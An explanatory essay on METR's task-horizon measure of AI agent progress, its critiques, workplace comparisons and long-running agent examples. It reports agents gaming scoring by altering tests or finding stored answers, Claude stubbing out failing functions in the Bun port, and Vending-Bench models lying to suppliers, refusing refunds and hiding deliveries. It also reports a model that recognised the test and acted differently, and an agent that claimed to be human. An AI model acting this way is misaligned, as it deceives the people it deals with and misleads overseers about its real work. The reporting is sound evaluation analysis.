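The next table shows the 50% horizon on TH1.1 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR calculates the intervals by recomputing the horizon thousands of times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
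| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 (METR added it in May) | Roughly 16 hours | Unreliable at this length | After |

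On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The values marked "before" come from METR's January announcement, so those for later models are probably somewhat too high. Even a 20% cut would leave Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, well within its interval.

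The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap, so the table is weak evidence of the gap between them. The growth since GPT-4 is clear, because the lowest plausible value for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 25 times the highest plausible value for GPT-4.

### Why the old tasks ran out

METR needs both tasks that an agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails in order to find the point where the agent succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Its results therefore showed a minimum level of ability but made an upper limit difficult to set.

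The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon is more than 12 times the lower end. That gap is 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody could tell whether AI progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical accident.

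A month after TH1.1 was released, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement that followed on social media, where one enthusiast saw signs of AI "taking off". Mythos Preview's result was good evidence that the model was very capable, but not that the trend had changed. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and leaves models above 16 hours out of its own trend lines.

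Adding longer tasks takes many hours of human work. Having three professionals attempt each of 100 tasks that take 100 hours would use 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of work for one person. Many attempts would also yield no usable time. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a minute. METR had human times for just five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest.

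### The update of November 2026

METR published its next version on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

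The coverage gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months, close to the 131 days that METR calculated for models released since 2023. This is consistent with the original figure of seven months, which described the whole period since 2019.

The longer tasks are hard enough that strong models fail some of them, which was no longer reliably true of the tasks in TH1.1. But they make the comparison with humans less certain, because their lengths are estimates. In the earlier suites, METR used experts' estimates or the times people took while checking a task's quality when it had no reliable human times.

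An expert's estimate that a project would take 200 hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the estimates for very long tasks are all twice as long as they should be, the newest models' measured horizons will also be about twice too long. Earlier models hardly ever completed such tasks, so their horizons would barely change. The chart would then show an extra doubling, about four months of progress, that had not happened. The long-run trend would still hold, but a claim that progress had accelerated in the past year might not.

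### Why supporters prefer it to AGI

The most obvious advantage of task horizon is that it has a unit, human time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that this provides a "common currency" for very different kinds of task. A programmer has a fair idea of what four hours of work involves, but few people could say what a system with an AGI score of 57% can do.

Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure because ordinary benchmarks tracked progress poorly over several years. Many use artificial tasks, and some include only questions that current models get wrong, which makes the comparison with people unfair. Models also soon score near the maximum on them. A test hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't usefully measure GPT-2, which would score close to zero. Task horizon put both models on one scale, although METR needed new tasks to keep extending that scale.

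Task horizon also follows a trend, so forecasters can find out quickly if they were wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Someone who forecasts AGI for 2050 may wait decades for a similar correction. However, Cotra's central forecast exceeded the 16-hour limit of METR's task suite at the time, so METR would have needed new tasks to test it properly.

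The third advantage is that nobody has to agree on an endpoint. *The Customer Is the Builder* estimates when its trend lines will reach a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000), so readers can choose the length that matters to them. Kwa and colleagues expected the 50% horizon to pass a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon started at 12 hours in February 2026, it would pass a working month in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in June 2027 at 131 days and in February 2028 at 196 days. All three dates are earlier than the original range, but they depend on a very uncertain starting point and on the trend continuing.

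As long as task horizon grows exponentially, disputes about its threshold shift forecasts less than disputes about the threshold for AGI. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% makes the horizon about five times shorter. That is a difference of 2.3 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, the stricter standard would delay reaching a given horizon by about ten months. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by comparison, changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the forecast by 69 years.

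Anyone who has to decide whether a system is AGI, such as a regulator or the judge of a bet, must still choose a task length, a success rate and a list of tasks. The length and success rate are easy to state, but choosing the tasks still requires deciding how broad the system's abilities must be. An agent could have a one-month horizon on software and be unable to remember a client's complaint from last week, if no task in the suite requires it.

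## Whether task horizon carries over to real work

METR measures task horizon with software tasks that a computer can score, but people often quote the results as evidence that AI can do a programmer's job, or anyone's. Whether the results support that is a matter of construct validity, which Nguyen and Fithian break down into five questions:

- Do the tasks resemble the real work we want to know about?
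- Can one number for a model's ability and one for a task's difficulty explain which tasks the model completes?
- Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and have the testers measured it well?
- Do tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI?
- Does the same increase in horizon represent the same gain in ability at every point on the scale?

Most critics have focused on how realistic the tasks are and what the human times mean. Nguyen and Fithian accept the tasks and times as given and ask how well human time predicts a task's difficulty for an AI.

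### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and fitted a curve to the relationship. The curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that took people longer were on average only a little harder for models.

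This affects how to read METR's chart, which gives every doubling the same height. Going from a two-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes 3.9 doublings, as does going from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours. But where difficulty barely rises with task length, a small gain in ability lets a model complete many longer tasks, so its horizon rises sharply. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely than one with a four-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length.

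Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon (60 minutes) is about four doublings above GPT-4's (3.5 minutes), and three of those doublings fall within the flat stretch. The chart therefore probably exaggerates the improvement between these two models compared with the improvement since. A straight line on the chart doesn't mean that ability grew at a steady rate.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's finding of exponential growth, and they found that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the chart may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The correction matters most for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which are no longer at the frontier. However, difficulty could also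 level off or rise steeply among much longer tasks, and METR's standard curve would not show this.

### From half the time to nearly always

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart based on 50% success does not address it. He was responding to claims that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly all the tasks. He points out that models would still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if METR required 80% or 95% success.

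The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into stricter ones in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves over each further stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays:

p = 2^(−t/h)

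Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person and h is the half-life, which is also the 50% horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent with a half-life of four hours would have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes.

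METR's 80% horizons are a test of the model. The table uses results from the original task suite. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) gives those for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h | 0.32h | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
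| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

The half-life model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well but not the two later models, which do much better on long tasks than their results on short ones would suggest. The figures also support Marcus, since the 50% horizon grew more than fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. The slow growth in the 80% horizon did not last. METR's chart puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview, although METR measured that model on the newer suite.

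In 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis, concluding that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", meaning a constant risk of failure per minute (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). He now thought the risk falls as a task goes on. That would help people use agents on long projects, because an agent that got through the first few hours would be fairly unlikely to fail after that.

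Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, and its risk of failure stays constant within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 4.1. Among longer tasks, most successes come from the easier ones, so the risk seems to fall during a task even though it never does. The curve alone can't even rule out that the risk rises within tasks.

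In METR's data, an agent's results on repeated attempts at the same task vary less than they would if every task of a given length were equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian report that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, while METR's formula would predict about 60%. Another analysis that Zhao cites, by Merlet Echavarría, found that requiring success in four attempts out of four makes the 50% horizon about 2.3 times shorter, compared with four times shorter under Ord's original model.

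Zhao used such repetitions to estimate how risk changes within a task. For the five frontier models in METR's original data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer suite, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao suggests that the pattern could also arise because human time is only a loose guide to difficulty.

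An agent's failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-5's were. If employers learned to recognise those tasks, they could get much better reliability than the 80% horizon suggests. Otherwise, they would still have to check everything.

### When an agent cheats

Automatic scoring creates another problem, because an agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding a stored copy of the answer or altering the test that its code has to pass. In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

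A simplified example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. An agent attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. With METR's formula and a slope of 1, counting the four cheating attempts as failures gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon of 13 hours. Leaving them out gives 67% and 40 hours, and counting them as successes gives 80% and 80 hours. The range would be much narrower if the suite contained many tasks that the agent clearly could not do, since those would limit how high the estimate could go.

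Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating what work an agent will deliver, because a client has no use for a program that only appears to pass its tests. But it can underestimate the agent's ability, since an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Researchers could find out by closing the loophole and rerunning those tasks. Until they do, the lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the safer estimate for practical work, but neither figure reliably places the agent on the trend line.

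### Other tasks, other horizons

Witkin's main complaint in *Against the METR graph* is that METR's tasks are contrived. Part of his evidence is METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. None requires the agent to cooperate or compete with other agents, and few involve a scarce resource or heavy penalties for mistakes. A programmer who accidentally deletes a customer's records cannot start again from a clean copy, as an agent in a test often can.

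METR accepted from the start that its results might not transfer to real work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. It thought capabilities were clearly growing very fast "in some sense", but the effect on the real world was unclear. Those remarks are about the models of early 2025, and they are more a reply to people who read too much into the chart than to Witkin, who doubts that it shows anything of substance.

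Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn from its researchers' peers. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that if METR's human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time would hardly change, so such errors matter mainly to someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular four-hour job.

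A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In METR's original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task that took people between two and four hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, there were only six such samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and AI companies were then wary of training their models in that area. A company could therefore have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR's newer, larger suite makes this harder.

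Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a much weaker predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which task length had little relation to success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If length hardly predicts success, one model can have a much longer horizon than another while completing about the same share of the tasks.

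*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents operate a computer, falls somewhere between these results and METR's. Agents struggled more often with tasks that people find harder, but they still struggled with 44% of the tasks that people find easy, compared with 57% of the medium ones and 76% of the hard ones. The researchers attribute the trouble with easy tasks to the need to see and interact with what is on the screen, which can make an agent fail within a minute. They conclude that METR's trends carry over only partly to using a computer. These figures are for agents from mid-2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

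### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can now compare benchmark results with records of what their staff ask agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without help. The table gives its two success rates for March and October. The last two rows are rough estimates from fitting METR's formula to those rates, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

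| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four months in METR's earlier chart. This is some evidence that ability at real work is growing nearly as fast as ability on the benchmark, though from a lower level. The implied 80% horizon barely moved, but it is much less certain because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the data. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only about eight minutes.

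Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and evaluating models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports August to October rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

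With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can change the overall success rate even if the agents stay the same. If 40% of the assignments are monitoring and 60% are writing serving code, agents with OpenAI's success rates would complete 47% of them. With the shares reversed, they would complete 57%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would overstate the improvement, or they may have trusted better agents with harder jobs, which would understate it.

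The measurements are also less direct than METR's. OpenAI's earlier report of the same name, published in September, explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person, without anyone timing people on the same work. The September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for agents working on their own, so the two reports' success rates are not directly comparable.

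Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. It covers only one period and so cannot show a trend.

### How large is the gap?

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models and just over six for Google's, or 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

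The benchmark horizons in this comparison are estimates. Naam did not have METR results for these models, so he used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points. An index score that was five points too high would therefore double the gap. The longest 80% horizon on METR's own chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google, although Mythos Preview is an older model from a different company.

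Naam raised OpenAI's workplace figure to allow for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment is reasonable and favours AI, and it can have a large effect. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible ones will complete only 72% overall. On the October curve above, using 72% as the threshold instead of 80% would double the horizon from 16 minutes to 32. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80%. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment does not alter his main conclusions, and he is probably right, since a factor of two would not close a 33-fold gap.

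Naam made no such adjustment for a larger difference in whose time each side counts. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam reports that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. Applying the full factor of ten would reduce his gaps to about threefold and fourfold. This holds only if the time estimates at OpenAI and Google refer to their own experienced staff. If they refer to a typical skilled programmer, the full gaps remain.

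Naam's choice of 80% also makes the gap look larger than it would at 50%. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures is about a seventh of the roughly 16 hours that METR found for Mythos Preview. One reason for the difference is that real tasks of the same length vary more. Someone at OpenAI might ask an agent to summarise a log file and then to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and a classifier might estimate 20 minutes for each. If the second job really needs a day, the agent's failure counts as a failure at a 20-minute task. Errors like this flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss, which found that differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length can change the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

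The three sets of tasks are not comparable. METR's suite consists of self-contained problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while OpenAI's data include whatever its researchers chose to delegate. Google's researchers delegate different work, so nine minutes against 16 does not show that Google's agents are worse. But the messiness that makes this an unfair test of ability is also part of real work. An employer whose agent fails at one in five short assignments has the problem that Naam describes, whether the agent lacks skill or the instructions were poor.

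According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check. Naam's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than his headline figures suggest. Benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of task an agent can do unaided in an office, but the error could be anywhere from about threefold to fortyfold, depending on whose time is counted and what success rate the employer needs.

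### Work that needs judgement

Much of the most valuable work in research cannot be scored automatically. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately. The choice of a new research direction cannot be checked this way, because it may take years to find out whether it was good. If models improve mainly where checking is easy, a horizon measured on checkable tasks will overstate their progress elsewhere.

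METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks meant to address whether task horizon carries over to real work. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

On the evaluation-design task, Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard for competent work. On that reading, the models improved noticeably within a year but had not yet produced an evaluation METR wanted to run.

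Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is evidence of progress, but it gives no doubling time. Nobody can tell from grades like these whether judgement is improving faster or slower than coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, one of the threshold sceptics mentioned earlier, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

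Designing evaluations is also hard. Many competent programmers would probably fail to produce one that METR's specialists found useful, so a low success rate does not show that models lack the judgement an ordinary job requires. To interpret the result, it would help to know how METR's staff rated evaluations by people with different levels of experience, without knowing who or what had written them.

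### A comparison that could settle it

The disagreement between METR's chart and the workplace data persists because the two use different agents, tasks, ways of estimating human time and standards of success. A better study would run the same agents, in the same harness, on both METR's tasks and workplace tasks, and change one thing at a time.

Researchers could draw 100 tasks at random from work that a company had already finished, and restore the files to the state they were in when each task began. They would time two employees who knew the project and two skilled newcomers as each did every task. AI agents would attempt each task several times, with the original instructions and the same access to documents. Reviewers who did not know who had done the work would decide whether to accept it, and automatic tests would also score it where possible. Researchers would also run the same agents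 on METR's suite. If the tasks averaged four hours, the human attempts would take 1,600 hours, less than METR collected for its original study.

If the agents' workplace horizon was close to their benchmark horizon when tasks were timed by how long newcomers took, but far below it when they were timed by how long employees took, knowledge of the project would explain most of Naam's gap. If agents often passed the automatic tests but reviewers rejected their work, the cause would be the scoring. If a large gap remained with newcomers' times and automatic scoring, the workplace tasks would be harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length, and METR's critics would be right about its task suite.

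Researchers could also give agents shortened versions of some tasks to learn about long projects. Zhao points out that existing data never include the same task at more than one length, so researchers cannot use them to measure how the risk of failure changes as work goes on. Repeating the whole study a year later, with new tasks from the same source, would test Naam's other claim, that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their performance on the benchmark.

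## How long agents work without human help

Companies often describe an agent's progress by how long it keeps working. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 had worked on its own for about seven hours, and later that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked for about thirty. METR put Opus 4's 50% horizon at under two hours and Sonnet 4.5's at between two and three. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because task horizon doesn't measure how long an agent keeps working.

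People use phrases like "how long an agent can work" for at least four quantities:

- Run time is how long the agent works by the clock. The run is unattended if no human steps in before the agent stops.
- Human working time is how long skilled people would need to produce the same result. Task horizon uses this unit.
- The time between interventions is how long the agent goes without an answer, a correction or an approval from a human.
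- Cost is the computing the agent uses, or the money someone pays for it.

Anthropic's figures of seven and thirty hours measure how long its models ran, while METR's measure how long people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR also counts failed attempts, whereas a company can announce its best run.

A long run can also consist of many short tasks. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes has to update 40 files, each of which would take a person ten minutes. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, the agent has a 91% chance of getting each file right, but only a 2% chance of getting all 40 right at the first attempt. If automatic tests catch every mistake, and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, allowing three attempts per file raises the chance of finishing to 97%. If each attempt takes the agent ten minutes, the run lasts just over seven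 hours, even though each file needs only ten minutes of human work. In practice, retries help less because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks.

### Eleven days to port Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large software project in which the four quantities differed widely. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one copy of the model wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

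| Quantity | The Bun port |
|---|---|
| Run time | 11 days from start to merging the code |
| Human working time | Three engineers for about a year, by Sumner's estimate |
| Time between interventions | Not recorded, but only minutes at one point |
| Cost | About $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices |

Sumner monitored the workflows on most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong, so the run was not unattended. About two minutes into the main translation, copies of Claude began interfering with one another's files, so he had the workflow forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted all the code to compile (convert into a program the computer can run), Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

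The task also suited this way of working unusually well. The agents had a complete program to copy and a test suite with more than a million checks, which worked whatever language Bun was written in. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the agents finished the first translation in about two days. None of it worked, and most of the remaining time went on fixing errors that the compiler and the tests found. A team designing a new product would not have such tests at the start.

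The port seems to work. Sumner counted 19 faults that it had introduced, all since fixed, and says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now runs on the new version. Willison supported this claim by finding a version of Bun that was not yet on general release in his own copy of Claude Code. The estimate of three engineers for a year is less certain, because nobody timed people on the same job. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

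### How much time users allow

Ordinary use looks very different. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell to about 42. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users had doubled and people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. If so, run times can fall without the agent getting worse.

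The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that growing trust and improvements to the product contributed, and that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

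Anthropic also contrasts the 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. Agents typically work several times faster than people, so speed alone could explain much of the apparent sevenfold gap. The smooth increase is better evidence of unused ability than the gap is, but it does not show that agents would succeed if people let them run longer.

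Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, though they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

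Stopping to ask a question shortens an agent's run, but it can make the agent more useful. An agent that asks which of two databases to delete stops within a minute, while one that guesses may work for three hours on the wrong database.

The figures come from one company's product, which is mainly for programming, and end in early 2026. They are good evidence of how programmers supervised agents at the time, but they provide little evidence of the longest run a newer model could manage.

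### A simulated year in business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year without human help. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

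The simulated year is different from both the time the agent runs and the time a person would spend on the work. A person who spent three hours a week on one machine would work about 150 hours a year. But a run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent has to keep track of orders, promises and prices throughout.

When Andon Labs published *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol followed with $14,428, then Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Running the simulated year cost $810 in computing with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

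According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, which is good evidence that they can stay on one job through thousands of steps. They still have room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result. This estimate does not come from testing people.

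The typical failures have changed. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much, paying one that had gone out of business and buying energy drinks for $6 each. More recent models bargain hard but often dishonestly. Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda, then told another supplier it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. It also refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. Astra had the highest score and never lied to suppliers, so dishonesty was not necessary to do well.

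But the score does not penalise dishonesty, and the instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance counts. The score also combines the ability to stay on the job with skill at bargaining. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports, citing Andon Labs, that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details from a paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as tricks by the testers, placed only small orders and came 12th. A model can therefore run for the whole year and still score badly because it treats the business as a test.

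Results from real businesses are worse so far. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recalls that a Claude agent running a vending machine in Anthropic's office at first lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents think up businesses and run them for real customers. The 15 businesses it lists had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Many new businesses lose money at first, so this is weak evidence about what the agents could earn in a year. It does show that they were slow to find customers, which the simulation largely supplies.

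### Sequoia's claim that this is AGI

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital makes the boldest claim for agents that work for a long time. Its *2026* calls them "functionally AGI", defining AGI as "the ability to figure things out". On this view, that ability takes knowledge, reasoning and persistence in trying until something works, and coding agents had recently acquired the third.

Its main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. In 31 minutes, the agent searches job titles, switches to conference talks, checks which speakers have a following online, and drafts an email to one promising candidate. The example shows the persistence Sequoia has in mind, but the essay does not say whether the candidate was interested or suitable.

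Sequoia presents this as an investor's definition and says it has no authority to offer a technical one. It also admits that agents still invent facts and lose track of what they are doing. But it has a financial interest in the claim, since it invests in technology companies and uses the essay to urge founders to build products around these agents.

The essay also mixes two of the four quantities, run time and human working time. Its claim that agents can work for hours at a time refers to run time. It then uses METR's trend to predict that agents will reliably complete a human expert's day of work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037, which are all amounts of human working time. At the rate of the Bun port, an agent would do a century of human work in about a year.

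Run time is a poor measure of ability because an agent that repeats the same failed repair for six hours runs longer than one that fixes the bug in 20 minutes. In Anthropic's study, 17% of the interruptions examined happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A model that became twice as fast would have shorter runs on the same tasks, although most users would consider it better.

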